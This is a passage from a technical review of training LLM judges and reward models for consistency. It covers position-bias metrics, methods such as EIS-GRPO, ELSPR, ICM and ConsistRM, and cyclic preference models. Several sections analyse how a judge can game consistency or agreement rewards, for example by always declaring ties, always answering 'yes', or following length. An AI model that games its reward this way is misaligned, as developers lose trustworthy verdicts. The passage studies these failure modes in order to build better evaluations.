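| Duplicated, 16 outputs | 51.1% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| Duplicated, 32 outputs | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 66.3% | 70.1% |

EIS-GRPO reduced the number of flipped pairs from 109 to 66. The number of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 27, but the number judged incorrectly in both rose by 16. Average accuracy improved by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance on 350 pairs. Consistent accuracy rose by 7.7 points, of which about 6.1 came from fewer flips and 1.6 from more correct verdicts.

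The problem is clearer in the duplicated baselines, which both raised consistent accuracy by at least 2 points while average accuracy fell. Balancing raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, but most of its gain in consistent accuracy also came from fewer flips.

The results were similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the team built to cover more kinds of reasoning. EIS-GRPO raised consistent accuracy from 37.7 to 45.0 percent, but average accuracy rose only from 53.4 to 54.8 percent. The share of pairs wrong in both orders rose from 30.9 to 35.5 percent. Increasing the group size from 16 to 32 outputs also raised EIS-GRPO's consistent accuracy more than its average accuracy, by 4.1 points compared with 1.3.

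EIS-GRPO looks better when compared with duplication using 16 outputs per prompt. That baseline also uses 16 outputs for each order, so the main difference is the joint term. EIS-GRPO's average accuracy was 3.1 points higher on JudgeBench and 1.8 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench, and it flipped less often on both. This is the best evidence that linking the orders helps, although 3.1 points on JudgeBench is only 11 pairs.

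### Consistent accuracy as a target

A judge's consistent accuracy can rise a lot without the judge learning anything about quality. For example, a developer could take the untrained CompassJudger, fix its sampling so that the same prompt always gives the same verdict, and sort the two answers alphabetically before showing them. The judge would then receive each pair in the same order every time, so swapping the answers could not change its verdict. If alphabetical order is unrelated to quality, the judge's expected consistent accuracy would equal its average accuracy of 64.7 percent, well above J4R's 56.9 percent. The judge would be as biased as before, but a swap test could no longer detect the bias.

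Consistent accuracy can also change which judge looks better. Xu and colleagues report that J4R outperforms GPT-4o by a relative 6.7 percent in consistent accuracy over three benchmarks. The table shows results for four judges on ReasoningJudgeBench, with the last two columns calculated as before.

| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Consistency | Average accuracy | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
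| J4R | 45.0% | 81.0% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 73.5% | 58.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 81.7% | 68.8% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 14.4% |

J4R and GPT-4o have almost the same consistent accuracy, but GPT-4o is right more often in a single comparison. J4R is about as consistent as GPT-4.1 but is wrong in both orders far more often. DeepSeek-R1 changes its verdict when the answers are swapped more often than any of the others, yet it has the highest average accuracy.

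Fewer flips can still help a developer who makes only one call per pair, because the verdict depends less on an arbitrary choice of order. A developer who runs both orders can treat a flip as a warning and send the pair to a stronger judge or a person, but this check misses errors that are the same in both orders. On JudgeBench, J4R gave stable verdicts on 284 pairs, compared with 241 before training, but a stable verdict was no more likely to be right.

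Consistent errors are common with other kinds of rewording too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined 23,170 cases in which a model answered several variants of the same question. The model made 2,014 errors, and in 60 percent of them its answers were highly consistent across the variants. In 78 percent of these, it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants, so a majority vote would not have corrected the error.

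Average accuracy over both orders is therefore a better main target, and developers should report the flip rate and the share of consistent errors alongside it. They should also check performance outside the training domain. J4R's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 77.8 percent on a test of helpfulness and safety, although it rose from 64.2 to 66.9 percent at judging summaries.

### ReflectRM and other successors

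Some 2026 papers report accuracy and sensitivity to order separately, which makes it easier to see what training achieved. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, trains a judge to compare both answers and its own written analyses. For each pair of answers, the researchers sample several analyses and teach the judge to prefer those that led to the right verdict. In use, the judge writes eight analyses and selects the one it generated with the most confidence. It then compares the other seven with that one and takes a majority vote among those it prefers.

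For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points and what the paper calls "positional consistency" by 10.2 points. The second measure counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, so it is consistent accuracy. Its average also includes JudgeBench, which the average for ordinary accuracy leaves out. On the four benchmarks that both averages cover, ordinary accuracy rose from 72.7 to 76.4 percent and consistent accuracy from 55.6 to 66.9 percent.

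By the same arithmetic, the share of pairs wrong in both orders rose from about 10 to 14 percent. This is a rough estimate because the team measured consistent accuracy on samples of 1,000 pairs from each of the four benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model became more consistent without getting more pairs wrong in both orders. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 75.1 to 77.3 percent and its consistent accuracy from 61.6 to 65.5 percent, while the share of pairs wrong in both orders stayed at about 11 percent.

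Part of the improvement that Qin and colleagues credit to training the judge on its own analyses comes from extra computation during judging. Averaged across the five benchmarks, the smaller model's consistent accuracy was 54.3 percent before training, 61.7 percent after training, and 64.5 percent with the eight analyses and the vote.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise reports accuracy and sensitivity to bias in separate columns. It trains a judge first on written examples and then with GRPO, using data designed to expose several biases. Most of the improvement came from GRPO, and leaving out this data roughly doubled the judge's sensitivity to bias.

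### Rewarding agreement without correctness

J1 and J4R reward correct verdicts, so a judge can't earn full marks by being consistently wrong. A reward for agreement alone, which gives 1 whenever the same answer wins in both orders, would give full marks to a judge that always picks the longer answer, or the answer that comes first alphabetically. An unbiased judge that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors in the two orders, averages only 0.82. Training would push this judge towards an irrelevant rule that it can apply without mistakes.

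If ties are allowed, a judge can avoid contradicting itself even more simply by always declaring a tie. Those verdicts are also transitive, so adding a reward for transitivity would not prevent this. The training has to include some information about which answers are right, or at least penalise verdicts that never vary.

The same risk arises with other kinds of consistency. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a chatbot's response broke any of 57 rules, then compared each judge's verdict with its verdicts on the individual rules. They trained a Gemma model to make its overall verdict match the separate ones, without using ground-truth labels. Inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. One broken rule makes "yes" the matching verdict, so a judge could have earned much of this reward by always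 answering "yes". However, the trained model still used all three possible verdicts and changed only 3.7 percent of its verdicts on individual rules. These checks rule out the crudest shortcuts, but they don't show that the new verdicts are more accurate.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, combine a reward for agreement with training on labelled examples. Their method has three stages:

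1. Supervised training teaches the judge to follow a stated rubric, explain its reasoning and give a verdict.
2. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of judgments about the same answers. The preferred judgment ignores features such as answer order, length and formatting, while the rejected one is swayed by them.
3. GRPO rewards the judge when its scores for single answers agree with its pairwise verdicts.

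The second stage thus targets answer order, while the agreement reward in the third stage concerns a different kind of consistency. But the two are related, because pairwise verdicts that always matched fixed scores could not flip when the answers were swapped, and could not form a cycle.

The 8-billion-parameter FairJudge agreed with human verdicts on 76.8 percent of a test set, compared with 69.6 percent for the model it was built from. Without the GRPO stage, it agreed on 74.5 percent, so rewarding agreement did not reduce accuracy here. Without the second stage, it agreed on 75.7 percent, but that comparison measures agreement with people, not how much the stage reduced flips.

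Yang and colleagues separately report how consistent a judge's scores are with its pairwise verdicts. This consistency rose from 60.6 to 65.5 percent, the highest of the nine models they compared, but FairJudge's scores and verdicts still conflicted in about a third of cases.

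## Using contradictions to clean or create training labels

Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders requires pairs with known answers. But antisymmetry and transitivity apply to every comparison, labelled or not, so researchers also use them where labels are scarce or unreliable. Researchers penalise contradictions during training, discard the labels that cause them, or search for a consistent set of labels.

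### A penalty for contradictions

Training penalties for models that contradict themselves predate language-model judges. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied them to natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If P contradicts H, then H must contradict P. If P entails H and H entails Z, then P must entail Z. These rules hold for any sentences, so training can penalise a model for breaking them even on unlabelled text.

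Logic deals in true and false, but training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore replaced "A and B" with the product ab of the two probabilities, and "A implies B" with min(1, b/a), which drops below 1 only when the conclusion is less probable than the premise. The negative logarithm of the result is the loss. With c for the probability of contradiction and e for the probability of entailment, the two rules become

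|ln c(P,H) − ln c(H,P)|

max(0, ln e(P,H) + ln e(H,Z) − ln e(P,Z))

Three more transitivity rules cover contradiction and neutrality. The team added all these losses, with adjustable weights, to the usual loss on labelled examples.

The same method gives two penalties for a judge:

antisymmetry: |ln p(x,y) − ln(1 − p(y,x))|

transitivity: max(0, ln q(x,y) + ln q(y,z) − ln q(x,z))

As before, q is the probability averaged over both orders, and the transitivity penalty applies to all six orderings of the three answers. If x beats y and y beats z 90 percent of the time each, x must beat z at least 81 percent of the time. If the judge picks x over z only half the time, the penalty for this ordering is ln(0.81/0.5), or about 0.48.

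This penalty ignores weak cycles. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x 60 percent of the time each, then q(x,z) is 0.40, which is above 0.60 × 0.60, so the penalty is zero. It starts only when the three rates exceed about 62 percent. Li and colleagues also list a different translation of "and" and "implies", from Łukasiewicz logic, which would give

max(0, q(x,y) + q(y,z) + q(z,x) − 2)

This version never penalises a judge that mixes several consistent rankings, because the three rates then sum to at most 2. A developer who wants to remove all cycles would need a penalty based on weak stochastic transitivity instead.

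Li and colleagues tested their losses on BERT, an early language model, using 100,000 unlabelled triples of photo captions. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.3 to 90.2 percent on one test set and from 84.0 to 84.2 percent on another. In one training run, the share of new caption pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell from 16.1 to 1.3 percent. But the model also predicted contradiction less often, on 4.7 percent of pairs instead of 18.7 percent. Among pairs it called contradictory in at least one order, the violation rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 60 to 24 percent.

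Compliance with the entailment rule, which is closest to transitivity of preferences, improved even less. When the model judged that P entails H and H entails Z, it failed to conclude that P entails Z in 16.0 percent of cases before the extra training and 15.1 percent after. The overall violation rate fell mainly because the model made fewer claims to which the rule applied. Making fewer such claims may be correct, since randomly chosen captions are mostly unrelated. However, Li and colleagues warn that without any labels, the losses can push every prediction to "neutral". Similarly, a judge that gives every answer a 50 percent chance incurs neither preference penalty.

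### Filtering a teacher's verdicts with ELSPR

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger teacher model, and the small judge can reproduce the teacher's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove contradictory verdicts before training. Their method has five steps.

1. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, compares answers from 14 language models to each question, in both orders.
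2. For each question, draw a graph with an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner. If the two orders disagree, draw arrows both ways, which counts as a tie.
3. Find the cyclic groups, which are sets of three or more answers where following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other. Ignore groups in which every pair is tied.
4. Redraw the arrows inside each group so that answers with more wins beat answers with fewer, and equal numbers of wins give a tie. Leave the arrows between groups alone.
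5. Keep the teacher's verdicts that match the new graph, about 80 percent of them, and fine-tune the small judge on these.

The filter removes flips as well as cycles, because the new graph has only one result per pair.

Yu and colleagues measure non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to cyclic groups. They tested the small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers from seven other models. Its non-transitivity averaged 64.3 percent across five question sets after training on all the verdicts and 50.5 percent after training on the filtered ones. Removing a random 20 percent of the data instead had almost no effect, so the improvement came from which verdicts the filter removed, not from the smaller dataset.

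These percentages can be high even when most answers are not in true cycles. In an extreme case, a judge could rank seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and worst flips when their order is swapped. That pair then has arrows in both directions, which link the bottom of the ranking back to the top and put all seven answers in one cyclic group. The score is 100 percent, although only one of the 21 pairs is inconsistent. Fewer flips could therefore explain much of the 13.8-point reduction.

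Agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent on average, with gains of 0 to 1.2 points depending on the training set. The filtered judge was much more transitive than its teacher, whose non-transitivity was 68.0 percent, but the teacher agreed with people slightly more often, at 68.9 percent.

### Does the filter remove errors or close calls?

In the conference version of the paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human annotators to check what the filter removes. The annotators agreed with each other on 34.4 percent of the discarded pairs and 52.6 percent of the kept ones. The model's verdicts matched human preferences on 51.2 percent of the discarded data and 80.6 percent of the kept data.

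People disagreed among themselves on the discarded pairs, and the model matched them about half the time, which would be chance level if there were only two possible verdicts. The discarded verdicts were therefore probably close calls, with about as many right as wrong. If the filter had mostly removed clear mistakes, people would have tended to agree with each other and disagree with the model. Yu and colleagues similarly attribute non-transitivity to "inherently ambiguous preference pairs", where the answers are nearly equal in quality or the criteria conflict. When criteria conflict, a cycle can reflect real preferences.

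Dropping close calls can still make training more efficient, because near-random labels teach a judge little. But the judge then trains on fewer close pairs, which are common when it has to reward answers from a single model. The filter also discards information about ties. The teacher must always name a winner, so when the new graph contains a tie, neither of the teacher's verdicts matches it and the filter drops both. Keeping such pairs with a target probability of 50 percent would teach the judge that they are close.

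### Rebuilding labels from a ranking

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues replace contradictory labels instead of only deleting them. Their method, REPAIR, gives each answer a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the answers by score and creates new labels that follow the ranking. This removes all contradictions and supplies labels for pairs that nobody compared. If the data do not determine which of two answers ranks higher, REPAIR adds no label for that pair.

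The team tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. These labels contained few cycles, so the team flipped a random 10 percent of them to simulate noise. REPAIR then turned the 14,800 noisy comparisons into 30,900 consistent ones. The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after training on each set.

| Training | Agreement with people | Same winner after a swap | Sets of five without a cycle |
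|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Noisy labels | 70.3% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Repaired labels | 70.1% | 91.2% | 95.4% |

Repairing the labels made the judge more consistent but did not bring it closer to human preferences. This is disappointing, because independent random flips are the easiest kind of error for a ranking to correct. Either the noise did little harm, or REPAIR introduced about as many errors as it fixed. The main experiment did not include a judge trained on the original labels, which would help show which explanation is right.

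The gain in consistency may not come from repair either. The repaired set is perfectly antisymmetric, so it evidently includes pairs in both orders. Adding a swapped copy of every original pair would give 29,600 comparisons, nearly as many as REPAIR produced.

Liu and colleagues argue that a judge's consistency is useful in itself when a sorting algorithm uses the judge, because such algorithms skip comparisons that transitivity makes unnecessary. In their test, Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5, but its judgments formed fewer cycles, and sorting with it gave a ranking slightly closer to the human one. But Mistral 7B's judgments formed fewer cycles than either model's, and sorting with it gave the worst ranking.

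### Creating labels with Internal Coherence Maximization

ELSPR and REPAIR both start from existing verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, create labels from scratch with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", that needs the label "true" or "false". ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

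U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM shows a pretrained language model all the labelled examples except one, records the log-probability the model gives to the missing label, and sums the results over all examples. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α, which starts at 50, balances the two terms.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step.

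1. Give eight examples random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
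5. Return to step 2 until every example has a label, revising earlier labels along the way.

ICM's only constraint on comparisons is antisymmetry, meaning that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must have opposite labels. ICM does not check transitivity, which could not apply to Alpaca, the team's main comparison dataset, because each query has only two responses.

This constraint was essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Such a set is highly predictable, since a model that has seen a hundred claims marked "true" will predict "true" for the next one. Requiring opposite labels for swapped claims rules this out. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the consistency term did only moderate harm because the search rarely collapsed to a single label.

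A judge trained on ICM's labels for Alpaca was 68.0 percent accurate, compared with 65.5 percent for one trained on labels from single human annotators. The team then used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons and trained a reward model, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, on those labels. The reward model scored about 79 percent on RewardBench, higher than one trained on 512 high-quality human labels but lower than one trained on 5,000 of them. The human labels helped most on difficult chat questions and mathematics.

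Wen and colleagues also trained two chat assistants with reinforcement learning, one using the ICM reward model and one using the human-supervised reward model. The assistants' average scores were about the same, but the ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they do not directly measure human preferences.

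### ConsistRM rewards stable verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge for agreeing with its own verdicts on the same prompt, a form of consistency that involves neither swaps nor cycles. The judge compares each pair of answers eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first answer and +1 if it favors the second. ConsistRM adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label.

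Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, but every earlier label favoured the second. The current average is −0.25 and the historical average is +1, so the total is +0.75 and the label still favours the second answer. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of +1, and the others receive −1. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its written explanation is among those most similar to the rest. If the total is zero, the pair receives no reward.

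Across four models, ConsistRM beat reinforcement learning on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points, averaged over five benchmarks. The abstract gives an average gain of 1.5 percent, but the four results average 1.3 points. Without the historical labels, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average fell from 73.5 to 70.4 percent, slightly below its score before training.

The method also reduced sensitivity to answer order, although it does not directly reward consistency between orders. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, consistent accuracy on RewardBench (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) rose from 69.7 to 74.2 percent, while ordinary accuracy rose from 78.6 to 80.3 percent. If ordinary accuracy is an average over both orders, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order fell from about 18 to 12 percent, and the share judged incorrectly in both orders rose from about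 12.5 to 13.6 percent.

ConsistRM uses human labels to select training examples, but not to compute the reward. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every example on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, so training focuses on pairs that the judge does not already get right every time.

### Why constraints cannot identify quality

All these methods face an objection that arose in research on what language models know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, without labels. The classifier reads each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and gives each version a probability of being true. Its loss for one question is

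[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, which has the same form as antisymmetry. The second discourages the classifier from assigning 50 percent to everything. The paper argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy such conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k, can reduce the loss to zero. If the feature is coded as 1 or 0, p(yes) can equal the feature and p(no) can equal one minus the feature. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

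The same argument applies to judges. Six answers have 720 possible rankings, all of which satisfy antisymmetry and transitivity. Only one ranks the answers by quality, assuming no two are equally good. Another may rank them by length, and the constraints do not distinguish between these two rankings.

The proof shows that wrong solutions exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Classifiers trained without labels had separated positive from negative reviews before the words were added. With the words, their accuracy fell to chance, and many instead detected which word the prompt contained. In another, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the classifiers learned to predict her opinion instead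 of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar problems.

### What the methods add to the constraints

Each method needs some other information to choose among the consistent solutions.

| Method | Source of information about quality | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency losses | Labelled examples | Systematic errors in the labels |
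| ELSPR | The teacher's verdicts | The teacher's consistent biases |
| REPAIR | Human comparisons | Biases that most annotators share |
| ICM | The pretrained model's concepts | Confusion with a more prominent concept |
| ConsistRM | The judge's earlier verdicts | Stable mistakes, including position bias |

ConsistRM's reward offers the least protection against position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would earn the maximum reward. The method worked because its labels were already 80 percent accurate at the start of training. Their accuracy then rose to 91.5 percent.

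Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar argument about methods of this kind. The pretrained model has already absorbed much human knowledge, so labels that are coherent but false should mostly score badly. This is a good reason to expect ICM to reject arbitrary rules, such as one based on the letter k. There is less reason to expect it to reject rules that the model also learned from human text, because labels that always favour the longer answer, or the answer that a character in the prompt endorses, may be very easy to predict from one another.

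Wen and colleagues themselves demonstrate that ICM can recover only a concept that the model already connects with the task. They built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and used ICM to label which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because the model did not associate good poems with the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when examples could be labelled by several different concepts. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Previous work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested contrast-consistent search and other techniques. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning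 even when prompted for factual accuracy. On news comments, they tended to detect toxicity even when prompted for something else. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

Some labels therefore still seem necessary, though perhaps only a few. Suppose a developer suspects that generated labels follow length instead of quality, and that human annotators are right 80 percent of the time. If the developer collects human labels for 11 pairs in which the longer answer is worse, most of those labels will favour quality over length in about 99 percent of such tests. But this works only for biases the developer has thought to check, and Canavan and colleagues worry most about features that people cannot detect.

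## Preference models that are antisymmetric by design and allow cycles

Training and cleaner labels make contradictions rarer, but the design of a preference model can rule some out. A scalar reward model with fixed scores rules out both flips and cycles. Other designs guarantee only antisymmetry, so the model can still learn cyclic preferences.

### Subtracting the swapped score

Take any function g(x,y) that reads two answers in order and returns a number, such as the log-odds that a pairwise judge picks the first one. Define

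s(x,y) = g(x,y) − g(y,x)

and let σ(s(x,y)) be the probability that x wins. Swapping the answers swaps the two terms, so s(y,x) = −s(x,y) and the two win probabilities always add up to 1. This works for any fixed g, without retraining, but takes two calls per pair. Under the logistic model described earlier, the position effect cancels and s is twice the judge's estimate of the quality gap.

Antisymmetry guarantees that swapping the two answers reverses the preference, but it doesn't guarantee that the preference is correct. If g is the word count of the first answer, the model prefers the longer one. If g comes from a judge that always picks the answer in first place with the same confidence, then s is zero for every pair, because the judge's output depends only on position and the subtraction cancels it.

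### The General Preference Model

Comparing six answers by subtraction takes 30 calls. The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only six. It reads each answer once, together with the prompt, and turns it into a vector. A fixed formula then scores each pair of vectors. With two coordinates per answer, the formula is

s(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

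This is the subtraction above with g(x,y) = x₁y₂. In matrix form, s(x,y) = (Rx)·y, where R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and rotates a vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. R is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry, so the score changes sign when the answers swap places.

For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from x to y. The smallest cycle therefore consists of three vectors 120 degrees apart.

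| Answer | Vector | Beats | Score | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | y | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| y | (−0.5, 0.87) | z | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| z | (−0.5, −0.87) | x | 0.87 | 0.70 |

These win rates add up to 2.11. As shown earlier, a mixture of consistent rankings allows at most 2, so GPM can represent preferences that no group of consistent raters could have. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which would make all three wins near-certain with the same vectors.

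The full model adds up the scores from several such two-coordinate blocks, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues hope that different blocks will capture different aspects of quality, such as correctness and style.

GPM can also represent rankings. If every answer has the vector (r, 1), the score is the difference in r, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. But the trained model fixes every vector's length at 1, so a single block can only approximate this. Vectors within a narrow arc behave almost like scores on a line, but in a wide arc, answers further apart can have a smaller margin. With answers at 0, 80 and 160 degrees, the first beats the second by 0.98 but the third by only 0.34.

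Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM is fully expressive, meaning that its formula can represent any pattern of preferences if the vectors are long enough. For any skew-symmetric table of scores between n answers, there are n vectors with 2n coordinates each that reproduce the table exactly. Their proof uses the vectors as a lookup table, in which half of each vector identifies the answer and the other half lists its scores against every answer, divided by two. The theorem doesn't show that a model with two to eight coordinates per vector, the range they tested, can learn the right vectors for answers it has never seen.

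### When a reward function exists

The main argument for allowing cycles is the Condorcet paradox, in which a group has circular preferences even though none of its members do. If three raters hold the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, a majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A single judge's choices can form the same cycle if it mixes these rankings.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can represent such majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. A reward r represents the preferences if r(x) > r(y) whenever a majority prefers x to y. The result applies to three or more answers and assumes that no pair is tied at exactly 50 percent.

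Rewards can match majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles, because an answer in a cycle would need a reward higher than its own. If there are no ties or cycles, each answer's number of majority wins can serve as its reward. Ties are a problem only if tied answers must also receive equal rewards. If x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z, then x's reward would have to be both higher than z's and equal to it.

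The theorem requires only that the reward be higher for the option the majority prefers in each pair. The Bradley-Terry model must also match the size of each majority, so it can fit badly even when the preferences contain no cycle.

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. If at least three raters rank n answers independently and uniformly at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With three raters and three answers, the chance is only 12 in 216, or 5.6 percent. The chance also approaches 1 exponentially fast if each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining answers with probability proportional to their weights, provided the weights stay within fixed bounds.

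But this second model implies that a random rater puts x above y with probability λₓ/(λₓ + λᵧ), where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the population's expected preferences contain no cycles. The cycles come from sampling a small panel, and adding raters eventually removes them if the weights differ and the set of answers stays fixed. The result gives good reason to expect cycles in the votes of a few annotators, but it isn't evidence that people's underlying preferences are circular.

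### What a policy can aim for

If there is a cycle, no answer is best, so a developer needs another target for the policy, the model being trained. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer. The target is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π and π′ are probability distributions over answers. At the solution, an equilibrium, no opponent can win more than half the time.

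In a symmetric cycle, each answer beats the next with the same probability a, which is above one half. Suppose a policy gives x, y and z with probabilities πₓ, πᵧ and π_z. Against an opponent that always answers z, it wins with probability

½ + (a − ½)(πᵧ − πₓ)

To avoid losing on average, the policy must give y at least as often as x. The other two opponents require it to give z at least as often as y, and x at least as often as z. All three probabilities must therefore be one third.

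In an uneven cycle of three answers, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If x beats y 90 percent of the time, y beats z 60 percent of the time, and z beats x 60 percent of the time, the margins above one half are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. So z has an equilibrium probability of two-thirds, and x and y have one-sixth each.

The equilibrium can be a single answer rather than a mixture, even when some answers form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 51, 52 and 53 percent of the vote, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth answer every time. They prove that, without ties, an equilibrium with a single answer exists if and only if one answer beats all the others, and that it is then the only equilibrium.

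They present mixed equilibria as a way to preserve minority preferences. The protection is limited, because in this example up to 49 percent of raters prefer another answer the policy never gives. The theorem also describes full optimisation, but in practice developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### GPM's results

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on one of the criteria, then labelled each pair using the criterion that gave the result needed for the cycle. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, GPM predicted every test pair correctly. A Bradley-Terry model scored 50 to 63 percent,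 and no scalar reward could exceed 67 percent, because it must get at least one pair in every three-way cycle wrong.

This confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so if two pairs from a cycle were in the training set, a model that had learned to expect cycles could infer the third. Zhang and colleagues also present a few UltraFeedback examples that they consider circular under fixed criteria, but selected examples can't show how common such cycles are.

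They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with newly trained models. The table shows the average scores, with GPM using two coordinates.

| Base model and study | Bradley-Terry | GPM | GPM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 80.3% | 5.5 points |
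| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.4% | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 0.7 points |

With Gemma, most of GPM's large lead over the Bradley-Terry baseline disappeared because the baseline improved by almost 5 points. The remaining lead can't come from recognising cycles in the test. RewardBench compares one better and one worse answer per prompt, and two answers can't form a cycle, so a scalar reward could in principle score 100 percent. The lead may instead come from GPM's extra coordinates or bounded scores making training easier.

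Zhang and colleagues also used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They made 12 comparisons between GPM and Bradley-Terry, covering two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training. GPM led to a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval in all 12, but to a lower one in 10 of them after correction for answer length. In the most extreme case, the answers averaged 3,249 tokens with GPM and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The researchers suggest that GPM may give higher scores to more comprehensive answers, but the judge's known preference for length explains the raw win rates at least as well.

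### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues argue that GPM mixes up cycles with an answer's overall advantage, which a model should keep separate. For example, GPM with a single block can't represent three answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. An answer beats only those within the half-circle anticlockwise from it, and three answers that form a cycle never fit into one half-circle. Two blocks are enough, because one can represent the cycle and the other the fourth answer's advantage.

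They also claim that, for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle to which GPM can't add a dominant answer. Their proof places the cycle's vectors identically in every block and shows that no answer can then beat all of them. But their two-block construction represents the same cycle in one block and leaves the other free, so the proof rules out only one arrangement of the vectors.

Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score:

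s(x,y) = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic score(x,y)

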